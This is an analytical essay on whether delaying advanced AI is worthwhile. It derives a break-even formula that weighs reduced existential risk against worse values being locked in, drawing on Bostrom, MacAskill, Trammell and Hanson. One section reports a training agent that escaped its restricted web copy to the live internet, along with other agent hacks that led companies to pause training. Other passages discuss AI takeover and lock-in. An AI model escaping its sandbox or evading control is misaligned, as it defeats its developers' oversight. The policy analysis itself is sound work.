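# Weighing expected losses from value change against risk reduction bought by delaying AI

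## What is being compared: a safer launch later, or today's values now

Many researchers expect AI to eventually become capable enough to set the course of civilisation for a very long time, and many of them also think that launching such a system could go disastrously wrong. One common proposal is for governments and companies to postpone the launch, through a pause or a slowdown. Safety researchers would then have longer to learn how to control the system or give it acceptable aims, which would lower the chance of disaster. But the people who hold power in 2040 will mostly not be the people who hold it now, and they may care about different things. If the launch then fixes their values in place, the delay will have made disaster less likely but led to a worse set of values.

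Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A delay may lower the probability of catastrophe, but it may also lower the worth of the future that follows if no catastrophe happens. Existing models handle these effects separately. Some weigh survival against the quality of the future but leave out time, while others look for the best launch date but leave out values. The calculations in later sections that combine the two approaches are new to this report and do not come from the papers they draw on.

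### Longtermism, catastrophe, value change and lock-in

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, largely because so many people may live in it. A longtermist choosing a site for nuclear waste would worry about a leak in the year 12,000 as much as about an equally harmful leak next year. The philosopher William MacAskill made the case for longtermism to a general audience in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In a critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) still agrees that "the future might be very big, and that matters a lot".

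An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. An asteroid that killed everyone would be one. An event that left survivors might also count, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth.

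Value change occurs when the people and institutions holding power come to be guided by different values. For example, British law protected the slave trade in 1780, but Parliament outlawed it in 1807 and the navy soon began to hunt slave ships. Almost everyone now regards that change as an improvement, but the term also covers changes for the worse.

Lock-in is a state in which the values in force become very hard to change. For example, a ruling party might hand its police, courts and army to AI systems that follow the party's doctrine. Human officials grow old, defect and change their minds, but software can be copied exactly and keep running. MacAskill thinks that advanced AI could let those in power keep their values in force indefinitely. Hanson doubts that immortality would be enough to preserve values, since firms, cities and nations outlive their members and their values still change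 a great deal.

Losses from value change overlap with existential risk, because locking in values bad enough to destroy nearly all of the future's worth is itself an existential catastrophe. Decisions about delay are harder when the change is milder and leaves a future well worth having, but a tenth or a third less good than it could have been.

### Why lost time costs a vast future almost nothing

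The best-known argument for patience begins with Bostrom's estimate of how many possible lives go unlived while humanity delays settling the nearby universe. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains very roughly 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, computers built around a star and powered by it might perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes some 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom gives a more cautious count, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still comes to more than ten trillion lives a second.

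Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though such numbers, taken alone, would make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that anyone could realistically cause would take away only a tiny part of the future, while an existential catastrophe would take away all or nearly all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

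The paper gives no working for that figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the future lasts L years if humanity reaches it, that each year is equally valuable, and that S is the probability of survival, meaning that no existential catastrophe happens. The expected value of the future is then S × L. A delay of T years shortens the future to L − T and raises the probability of survival to S + ΔS. Waiting pays if

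(S + ΔS)(L − T) > S × L,

which rearranges to

T < L × ΔS / (S + ΔS).

If L is one billion years and ΔS is 0.01, the right-hand side is at least 10 million years, because no probability exceeds 1. If survival after the delay were only an even chance, it would be 20 million. A billion years is a low figure for the lifespan of galaxies, which is why Bostrom writes "over". By the same formula, the delays people actually propose need only a tiny increase in the probability of survival to be worthwhile. For a ten-year delay, an increase of one part in a hundred million is enough.

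Bostrom therefore argues that, for standard utilitarians, the instruction to maximise expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion also holds for any other view that adds up value across lives and does not discount the future for being far off, and Bostrom thinks it still holds with some discounting. It is weaker for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist anyway, because many of those now alive would die during a long wait.

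*The standard case for delaying AI*, by Matthew Barnett, sets out how this reasoning applies to AI in order to dispute it. Slower development, the argument goes, leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the risk that AI systems will have values at odds with human interests. If losing time also does almost no harm, then almost any delay that improves safety seems worthwhile.

### What the argument leaves out

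In the inequality above, a year of the future is worth the same whether the future begins in 2030 or ten million years later. The calculation therefore includes the possibility that delay makes the future shorter, but not that it makes the future worse.

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worthwhile. He defends this as a weak assumption, since a civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster would probably also be able to provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But it might not choose to, just as a slaveholding society could free everyone in it and does not. A choice between launch dates also depends on how much better than minimally favourable each future would be. Bostrom equates safety with the probability that colonisation eventually occurs. By that measure, settling the supercluster under mediocre values is a complete success, unless the values are so bad that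 the result amounts to an existential catastrophe.

A lock-in of worse values does not take a slice off the front of the future. It lowers the quality of every year that follows. Suppose that a ten-year delay leads to a launch under somewhat worse values, that those values persist, and that each later year is 1% less good as a result. Over a billion years the loss equals ten million years of the better future, a million times the cost of the lost decade. In terms of risk, if survival is otherwise close to certain, a permanent 1% fall in quality costs about as much as one percentage point of extinction risk. (The exact rate of exchange depends on how likely survival is, and the next section derives it.)

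The losses from value change and from extinction are both shares of the whole future, so the future's size doesn't affect how they compare. This removes the main support for Bostrom's conclusion, because a bigger future makes a lost decade matter less relative to extinction but doesn't do the same for worse values.

Writers on the long-run future have drawn this distinction before. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the entry *Astronomical waste* separates the losses from delayed expansion into space from those caused by "failed (or flawed) expansion". Worse values would make expansion flawed. A related entry reports the view that "where we end up" matters more than "how fast we get there", and uses the term "trajectory changes" for changes in where we end up. People usually cite this view as a reason not to hurry, but it can also be a reason not to wait if waiting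 changes where humanity ends up.

Expected changes in values can also strengthen the case for delay. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill wants humanity to make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. He would accept many centuries of what he calls the long reflection, a stable and safe period for debating what a good society would be. People who expect values to improve in this way face no trade-off, because delay would bring both greater safety and better values. The trade-off arises only for people who expect values to decline, or who think decline is likely enough to worry about.

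### The case against delay

Those people can put their case as follows.

1. The values that would guide an early launch are better than the values likely to prevail after a delay.
2. The values in force at launch persist and go on shaping the long-run future.
3. The loss from launching under worse values exceeds the gain from the risk that the delay removes.

Therefore, delay lowers the expected value of the future.

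The last premise implies the others, since there is no lasting loss to compare unless values get worse and stay worse. Later sections still test each premise separately, because critics of the argument reject different ones.

The claim about early and late values is comparative, so someone with a low opinion of present leaders can accept it if worse ones are likely to replace them. The comparison is between an earlier launch and a later one, both in the future, which makes "today's values" a loose shorthand. The values that matter are those of whoever controls the launch on each date. Public opinion matters only as far as it influences them, and a government could become crueller over a decade even if the country's people became kinder.

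The argument works only if the values in force at launch persist for a very long time. If they governed the first thousand years and then gave way to whatever would have prevailed anyway, the damage would be a thousand years of somewhat lower quality out of a billion, which is as negligible by Bostrom's arithmetic as a lost decade. So Hanson's doubts about stable values, if they are right, threaten the whole case against delay. They weaken the case for delay much less, at least where the danger is extinction, because extinction persists without anyone having to maintain it.

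A reader who accepts that values will decline and that the decline will persist may still favour waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay lowers the future's quality by 3% and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Expected value then rises from 0.80 to about 0.87 of the value of a certain, undamaged future. If the delay cut the probability only from 2% to 1%, with the same 3% loss of quality, expected value would fall from 0.98 to about 0.96.

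### From eleven days to no fixed end

The delays under discussion in late 2026 vary greatly in length, and AI companies have already carried out the shortest ones. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI was working on a search task that was restricted to a stored copy of the web. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the network's filtering, reached the live internet and got into a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, until it could confirm the fix and probe the system for other weaknesses. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted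 environments and found further flaws, which the company repaired.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes another stoppage that summer, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for release. The company's largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold for longer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. The relevant delay, T, is the number of years by which the launch of civilisation-shaping AI moves, and none of these stoppages is quite a delay in that sense. Eleven lost days at one company might move that launch by eleven days, or not at all if a competitor would have got there first.

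Proposals for deliberate delay start at around a few years. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that the best wait is typically a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. (Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.) The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes about a decade. In its scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen speaks of spreading development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year that the present course might allow.

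Other proposals have no end date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computing power used in training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett mentioned earlier.) The halt would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom reads them as favouring superintelligence after some very long wait. The campaign group PauseAI also seeks a global pause by treaty. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company's leaders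 published on November 30, is harder to place on this scale because it concerns limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The case against delay applies much more to some parts of this range than to others. Suppose, for illustration only, that worsening values reduce the future's quality by 0.2% for each year of delay, and that the whole loss persists. The table compares this loss with the time lost to delay, for a future of one billion years.

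| Delay | Share of the future lost to waiting | Share lost to worse values |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.000000003% | 0.006% |
| 5 years | 0.0000005% | 1% |
| 10 years | 0.000001% | 2% |
| 100 years | 0.00001% | 18% |

The expected loss from delay itself is negligible in every row, as Bostrom said it would be, but the loss from worse values is negligible only in the top row. At this rate, an eleven-day pause that removed even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of extinction would be worthwhile if survival were otherwise likely. In practice, values hardly drift in eleven days because the same people remain in charge, unless the pause happens to span an election or a coup.

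A delay from 2030 to 2040 spans at least two American presidential elections and is enough time for much of the leadership of governments and AI companies to turn over. With an open-ended moratorium, nobody can choose the length of the delay, T, in advance. It will depend on whoever governs the treaty in 2050 or 2080, and their values are the ones in doubt.

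## The break-even formula: how much worse values may get before a delay stops paying

In the invented cases above, a 3% loss of quality was worth accepting to halve a 20% risk of catastrophe, but not to halve a 2% risk. The gain and the loss are equal at some risk between those two. Finding that break-even point requires a scale that covers both the chance of extinction and the quality of the future if we avoid it. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell supply one in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a world with advanced AI. They use it for a different purpose, to argue that people who care about the long run should work on improving the future as well as on preventing extinction.

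### One scale for survival and quality

MacAskill and Trammell define the value of a future as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Extinction scores 0 and a "best feasible" future scores 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution over how valuable the future will be, so that person gives a score above 1 a probability of 1 in 10,000.

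They begin with total expected value, which is the value up to 2100 plus the value afterwards. Longtermists think nearly all of it lies in the later part, so the part before 2100 drops out. What remains depends on whether civilisation survives this century, whether it then lasts for some very long period, such as a billion years, and how good the future is if it does both. A civilisation that dies out soon after 2100 adds almost nothing on this scale. So

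value ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later, given that) × expected quality if both happen.

The middle term drops out as well, because they assume that nobody can affect it and that it is the same for every option. Multiplying every option's value by the same number doesn't change which option is best.

Next they loosen the meaning of survival. If only a future worth exactly nothing counted as failure, most takeovers by AI with alien aims would count as survival, since few such futures would be worth precisely zero. They therefore count as failure anything that all but guarantees, by 2100, a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. In their view this is how people already use the phrase "existential catastrophe". S is the probability of avoiding such an event. F, which they call Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids one both this century and later.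 The result is

expected value ≈ S × F.

Some of these simplifications need care when comparing launch dates. Later survival cancels only if civilisation is equally likely to last after an early launch as after a late one, which might not hold if a delay ended in a launch under reckless leaders. MacAskill and Trammell concede that people can affect later survival, but they think that allowing for this would strengthen their argument. The 2100 cut-off is also awkward, because a moratorium until 2110 would remove all risk of a disastrous launch this century simply by moving the launch into the next. In the calculations below, S therefore covers the launch whenever it happens.

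### Why removing all the risk offsets a smaller fall than it seems

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. With the risk unchanged, raising F to 100% would bring expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F to just 12.5% would gain as much as removing all the risk, because 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%.

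It is tempting to run this backwards and conclude that a delay which removed all the risk could afford to lower F by 2.5 points, to 7.5%. In fact it could afford only 2 points, to 8%. When F rises to 12.5% and the risk stays, there is still one chance in five that the improvement comes to nothing, so 2.5 points are worth only 2 in expectation. When a delay removes the risk and lowers quality at the same time, survival is certain and each lost point costs a full point. (In the same way, a price that has gone up by 25% needs only a 20% cut to return to where it was.)

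The 36-fold ratio itself has little bearing on delay. MacAskill and Trammell calculate it for other starting points and get results from about 2, with S at 65% and F at 50%, to 9,801, with S at 99% and F at 1%. They favour about 100. But these ratios reflect how far quality could rise, and someone who fears that values will get worse during a delay worries about how far it could fall. If F is 10%, it can fall only 10 points before the future is no better than extinction. The room for improvement matters more to someone who expects values to improve. Raising F from 10% to 20% would double expected value, whereas removing every risk would raise it by only a quarter.

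### Deriving the break-even loss

MacAskill and Trammell do not use their model to evaluate a delay, so the following derivation is new to this report. Suppose that a delay raises the probability of survival from S to S + ΔS and lowers F by a proportion d. If d is 5%, for example, an F of 10% becomes 9.5%. Waiting pays if

(S + ΔS) × F × (1 − d) > S × F.

F appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

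d < ΔS / (S + ΔS).

The right-hand side is the break-even loss, d*. If quality falls by exactly this proportion, waiting and not waiting have the same expected value.

The same fraction appeared in the inequality reconstructed from Bostrom's argument, because losing 1% of the future's years reduces its total value as much as lowering the quality of every year by 1%.

If the chance of survival is 80% without a delay and 90% with one, the delay saves an average of ten worlds out of a hundred. But the decline in values affects all ninety that survive, including the eighty that would have survived anyway. If each of the ninety loses a ninth of its value, the total loss equals the value of the ten worlds saved. The break-even loss is therefore a ninth, or 11.1%, as in the third row of the table.

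| Survival without delay | Survival with delay | Break-even loss, d* | If F starts at 50%, it may fall to | If F starts at 10%, it may fall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 85% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 9.4% |
| 80% | 90% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 33% | 6.7% |

Because F cancels, people who disagree about how good the future will be can still agree on d*. They can also use different benchmarks. Someone who thinks the best feasible future is twice as good as others suppose will halve F for both launch dates, which leaves the proportional loss unchanged.

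The formula doesn't work when people state the loss in percentage points. A fall of 3 points is a 6% loss if F starts at 50%, but a 30% loss if it starts at 10%. For a delay that raises survival from 80% to 90%, a 6% loss is acceptable, but a 30% loss is nearly three times the break-even level. A forecast that worse values will lower F by 3 points is therefore useful for this decision only with an estimate of F.

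### What a point of safety is worth

The formula gives the largest loss of quality that a given reduction in risk can offset. A delay that removes one percentage point of risk breaks even at a quality loss of 1.0% if the probability of survival starts at 95%, 1.2% if it starts at 80%, 2.0% if it starts at 50%, and 9.1% if it starts at 10%. If survival starts at 80% or more, a delay that removes only a tenth of a point breaks even at a loss of little more than 0.1%.

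For someone nearly as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky and Soares, worse values are hardly an objection to delay. A person who puts the chance of survival at 5% and believes a long halt could raise it to 50% should accept losing up to 90% of the future's quality.

The formula sets a low limit for someone who is optimistic about AI risk. The probability of survival can't exceed 100%, so d* can't exceed 1 − S, the risk without a delay. Someone who puts that risk at 5% should reject any delay they expect to lower the future's quality by more than 5%, even if it would make the launch perfectly safe. Two people with identical forecasts of how values will change can therefore disagree about delay because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

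Halving the risk is worth more when the risk starts higher. It makes up for a 1% loss of quality if the risk starts at 2%, and for a 33% loss if it starts at 50%.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains an example with the same structure, though it concerns bioweapons rather than the launch of AI. In the example, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Following Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would mean choosing the world government, and the paper offers the case as a reason to reject that rule.

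The formula gives a break-even loss of 1% in quality for the world government, so a 5% loss is five times too large. The size of the century's other risks doesn't affect this answer, provided the government leaves them unchanged, because they reduce both sides of the comparison by the same proportion. The government would be worth having only if it removed a bioterrorism risk of more than 5%.

Forethought also splits the effect of any action into an "existential impact" and a "trajectory impact". In the notation used here, the net gain from a delay is

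ΔS × F − (S + ΔS) × F × d.

The existential impact, ΔS × F, is the value of the extra chance of survival at the old quality. The trajectory impact is the quality lost in every future that survives, so it is multiplied by the new, higher probability of survival. Suppose that survival rises from 80% to 90% and that value change lowers F by 5%, from 10% to 9.5%. The gain is 1 point on the scale from 0 to 100 and the loss is 0.45, so the delay has a net benefit of 0.55 points. Setting the whole expression to zero gives d* again.

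### Objections to splitting value in two

The threshold for near-zero value is somewhat arbitrary. A future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one is a catastrophe under the definition, while a future worth 0.2% counts as survival. Some AI takeovers and some human coups therefore lower S, and others lower F. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive but say they could not find a better division. Their division at least puts the classic takeover, in which nearly all value is lost, under S. They considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but rejected this because the boundary is very blurry and a future outside human control might still be worth something. They think some people should be working to make such futures better.

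The choice of survival threshold barely affects S × F, but it can make the break-even formula badly misleading. Suppose that in 80 of 100 worlds people stay in control and the future is worth 12%, while in the other 20 AI takes over and the future is worth 0.2%. With the threshold at 0.1%, every world counts as surviving, so S is 100% and F is about 9.6%. With the threshold at 0.3%, S is 80% and F is 12%, so expected value is still about 9.6%.

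Now suppose that a delay prevents all twenty takeovers. With the lower threshold S doesn't move, and anyone who looked only at ΔS would conclude that the delay could justify no loss of values at all. With the higher threshold S rises by 20 points and d* is 20%. The sensible remedy is to count every AI takeover as a failure of survival, whatever it is worth. (A later section gives takeovers a value of their own.)

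Human coups can also blur the comparison. If worsening values make it more likely that a regime will come to power and destroy nearly all of the future's worth, that extra risk lowers S, not F. A delay that cuts the risk of AI takeover by 10 points but adds 2 points of this risk raises survival by only 8 points. The formula should use the 8-point gain, and d should exclude the loss from that regime so that it isn't counted twice.

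The possibility of aliens makes AI takeover still harder to classify. An AI that filled space with worthless structures might displace aliens who would have made good use of the same resources. Its effect on the universe would then be strongly negative rather than near zero, so the definition would count the takeover as survival. MacAskill and Trammell say they don't want to win the argument by relabelling work against takeover as work on Flourishing. To compare the two kinds of work, they propose measuring value from a different baseline, in which AI without feelings or worthwhile goals takes over and spreads. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, work to prevent a takeover by valueless AI likewise doesn't count as work on Flourishing.

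When MacAskill introduced the series on the EA Forum in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), several readers objected that getting through this century isn't enough, because civilisation also needs a lasting reduction in risk. MacAskill replied that a high risk of later extinction would reduce the value of both survival and flourishing this century by the same proportion, so it wouldn't affect the comparison between them. That reply works for delay only if later survival doesn't depend on the launch date.

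Another commenter pointed out that survival is good only if the future it leads to is good. Most wild animals may have bad lives, and a future civilisation might create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. MacAskill accepted the general point, but he expects wild animals to matter little in the long run because digital minds could outnumber them by more than a billion to one in this solar system alone. The break-even formula applies only if F starts above zero. If F were negative, a delay that made survival more likely would make matters worse. If a delay pushes a positive F below zero, d exceeds 100% and no gain in safety can compensate.

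On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, a commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* called MacAskill far too optimistic about survival and considered estimates of disaster below 10% untenable. MacAskill answered that the illustration already used a 20% risk. With F at 10% or less, flourishing offers more to gain than survival as long as the risk is below 90%, though the argument weakens as the risk rises. The break-even formula applies at any level of risk, and a higher estimate of the risk raises the loss of values that a given cut in risk can justify.

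The commenter also suspected that survival and flourishing depend on the same thing, since success in giving AI acceptable aims would probably secure both. S and F may well be linked, and a later section covers the consequences. The formula allows for this link if F is averaged over the worlds that survive for each launch date, because d then includes any change in which worlds survive.

### What the published models leave out

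Work on the timing of AI predates the SF model but compares different things from it. Bostrom surveys this work in the 2026 paper on superintelligence. Binder (2021) weighs the risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. Jones (2024) asks how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction, and Houlden (2024) explores versions in which a pause allows safety to progress. Aschenbrenner (2020) argues that faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening a dangerous period, even if it raises near-term risk.

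The quality-of-life weight in Bostrom's models differs from F because it compares life before superintelligence with life after it. In the models, life after a successful launch is equally good whether the launch comes next year or in twenty years, so they cannot represent a launch that is safer but governed by worse values.

Economists have also asked how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares total welfare with and without AI capable of transforming the economy, from the viewpoint of a benevolent planner who weighs growth against a higher chance of extinction. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends a model by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski with more realistic patterns of risk, effects that persist for varying lengths of time, and different ways the future's value might grow. It covers the value of reducing risk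 but not when to launch AI.

The forum post *Pausing AI is positive expected value* comes closer to the practical question. It assigns values to futures in which AI goes well or badly, relative to a future without AI, and concludes that no reasonable numbers count against pausing soon. It answers the objections that a pause forgoes the benefits of good AI and that halting progress is itself a disaster. A decline in values is a different objection, which counts against a pause whenever the expected loss exceeds d*.

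*Beyond Existential Risk* contains most of what a break-even formula needs. It splits the effects of an action into survival and quality, and lists changing the date of advanced AI among the ways to influence lock-in. It also suggests that international agreements or caps on computing power could give humanity more time to deliberate. But neither the survival term nor the quality term depends on time, and the paper presents delay mainly as a chance for values to improve.

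The closest published model of waiting while values change is *A Model of Value Drift*, a summary of a master's thesis in economics. Its example is a government that wants to make a large, irreversible investment in climate technology. More research might reveal a better technology, but a movement sceptical of climate action may win the next election and drop the project. In the model, each generation either makes an irreversible decision or leaves it to the next, and someone must decide by the last period. Later generations know more, but their preferences have drifted.

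The thesis first considers a planner who gives every generation's preferences equal weight. If knowledge keeps improving, the planner usually prefers to decide later. Deciding earlier may be better if preferences differ widely in the near term and then converge, because an early decision takes more account of the generations that disagree most.

Without a planner, generations can decide too early. A generation might gladly let its immediate successor decide, but that successor would pass the decision on, as would the one after it. An early generation therefore decides for itself to keep the decision from passing to distant generations, and forgoes knowledge that would have benefited everyone. If preferences instead vary randomly around a constant average, a generation waits only when its own preferences are close enough to that average.

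The best time to act depends on the pattern of value drift as well as its amount. One commenter on *A Model of Value Drift* had previously treated drift as a yearly chance that a philanthropist's heirs would take the money and waste it, which simply adds to the discount rate. The commenter noted that if values are instead certain to change a little each year, it may be best to act much sooner, because the small changes accumulate and each year's decision-maker decides again whether to wait.

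Waiting in this model brings better information but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the model doesn't include one. The planner also treats all generations' values as equally valid, so a cruel generation's preferences count as much as a kind one's. Earlier generations would see a drift towards cruelty as a loss, but it wouldn't lower the quality of the future as F measures it. As of December 2026, no published model appears to combine a launch date, a risk of catastrophe that falls with waiting, and values that may get worse in the meantime.

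## How a change in values becomes a loss of future value

The break-even loss, d*, is a fall in F, the quality of the future, which nobody can observe. People can observe, or try to forecast, changes in attitudes or in who holds power. For example, a survey might show less concern for foreigners, a governing party might turn against free elections, or a harsher chief executive might take over an AI company. Such changes reduce F only if they last and the quality of the future depends on them.

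Persistence, λ, is the share of a value change present at launch that goes on to shape the long-run future. If a cruel government oversees the launch but its outlook dies out within a century, λ is close to 0. If AI systems enforce that outlook for as long as civilisation exists, λ is 1. Elasticity, ε, is the percentage fall in F that results from a lasting 1% worsening of values. Together they give

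proportional loss in F = λ × ε × proportional worsening of values.

MacAskill and Trammell's model takes F as its starting point and includes neither conversion, so this formula is an addition to their work.

Suppose that people with good values, by whatever standard the reader uses to judge F, hold 60% of the power in a society, and that their share falls to 54% during a delay. Relative to where they started, values have worsened by 10%. If half of that change persists (λ = 0.5) and F falls by the same percentage as the lasting change (ε = 1), the loss is 5%. A delay that raised survival from 80% to 85% would still be worthwhile, because its break-even loss is 5.9%. If ε were 2, the loss would be 10% and the same delay would do more harm than good. If λ were only 0.05, even an ε of 3 would give a loss of 1.5%.

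### How AI could make values last

Values have rarely stayed fixed for long. People die, their children disagree with them, institutions drift from their founders' purposes, and rivals conquer or outcompete them. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change. The fourth essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), describes the mechanisms.

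The main account of how values could be locked in comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) In its example, one country dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. The country trains an AGI to understand the constitution, gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution, and puts it in charge of police and military robots, which also stop anyone from building robots with other loyalties. It stores copies of the AGI in several places in case of attack. As the enforcing systems learn and change, the country restarts an original copy to check that they haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves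 by treaty in the same way, provided that each could verify the aims of the other's AI systems.

Death would no longer remove old rulers either. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train a close imitation of it, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even a ruler who expected to die could design the next generation to agree with him, because most new minds would probably be AI systems whose builders chose their preferences. A dictator would not need to spy on such subjects. A democracy might also fix its values by accident, if everyone created minds that shared the morality of the day and no later generation questioned it. People might also edit themselves. A zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and ordinary citizens might feel pressure to make their disgust at some unpopular view permanent.

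Other developments would reduce the shocks that have toppled regimes. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every technology it ever will, inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. A single dominant state would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, defence may become much easier than attack, especially between stars, where an invader would have to cross light years in view of the defender. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems will be easy to defend. The first settlers could then keep what they claimed, and the division of space would persist even if the owners later changed their minds about how to use it.

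A regime can reach permanent control in stages. If its leaders can hold power for ten years, they can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether control becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table gives three invented cases, each with a 10% risk of losing power in the first decade.

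| Risk of losing power | Chance of keeping it for a billion years |
|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | effectively zero |
| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | about 6% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much each time, with periods again doubling in length | about 81% |

A regime with a constant risk lasts about a century on average, a tiny fraction of a billion years. In the middle case, the yearly risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to the regime's age, but the regime still loses power eventually. MacAskill notes that the risk must fall faster than that for the regime to have any chance of lasting forever. So a launch government could be very secure by historical standards and still leave λ close to zero.

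MacAskill thinks lasting effects are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that a country with a small lead could soon become dominant. This upheaval would give leaders a reason to secure their position at least temporarily, and much longer lives would give them a selfish reason to keep it. Judging by history, many would try. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and within a century and a half the sect had disappeared from Europe. Even well-meaning rulers might think it reckless to risk being replaced by fascists one day.

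He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That reduction covers everything that might be settled this century, including who owns which stars, and would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved until later centuries, so the figure is not an estimate of λ.

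Even if someone could lock in values after the launch, λ is high only if the values that last are the ones that changed during the delay. If a general seizes control of the launch in a coup, his own character will matter far more than whether people with good values held 60% or 54% of the power the day before.

### Why a change might wash out

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce a takeover. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* notes that biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. Software doesn't age, but it still decays as the systems around it change. Hanson thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's 2022 book that could lead to permanent control is a single AI rapidly outgrowing everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely. The 2025 essay partly addresses this objection, since binding treaties and defensible star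 systems don't require a single winner. Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This matters little for comparing launch dates, because values that governed for a billion years would have shaped an enormous amount of the future.

Competition among AI systems might also keep values changing. A system that insists on successors with exactly its own values must check every new design, and may avoid making copies it can't verify. A system that cares only whether its successors thrive can expand faster. The careful system could copy its rival's strategy for now and pursue its own aims later, but only if keeping those aims intact in the meantime takes few resources, and nobody knows whether it will. The blog post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, which considers lock-in plausible, still calls the idea a weak point in its series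 on why this century may matter more than any other, and describes the series' main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Continued competition need not reduce λ to zero. Animals still carry genes and habits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. But nobody at the time could have predicted which traits would survive, and an influence that can't be predicted is little help in choosing a launch date.

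This doubt can also weaken the case for delay. If values keep changing after the launch, the values of an AI that has taken over may change too, which would make a takeover a less permanent loss. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. MacAskill points out that calling this outcome worse is a judgement about the quality of a civilisation, like comparing a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. Someone who treats a rogue AI's aims as permanent and a human government's as temporary needs a reason for the difference. This argument does not apply to extinction that leaves no successor.

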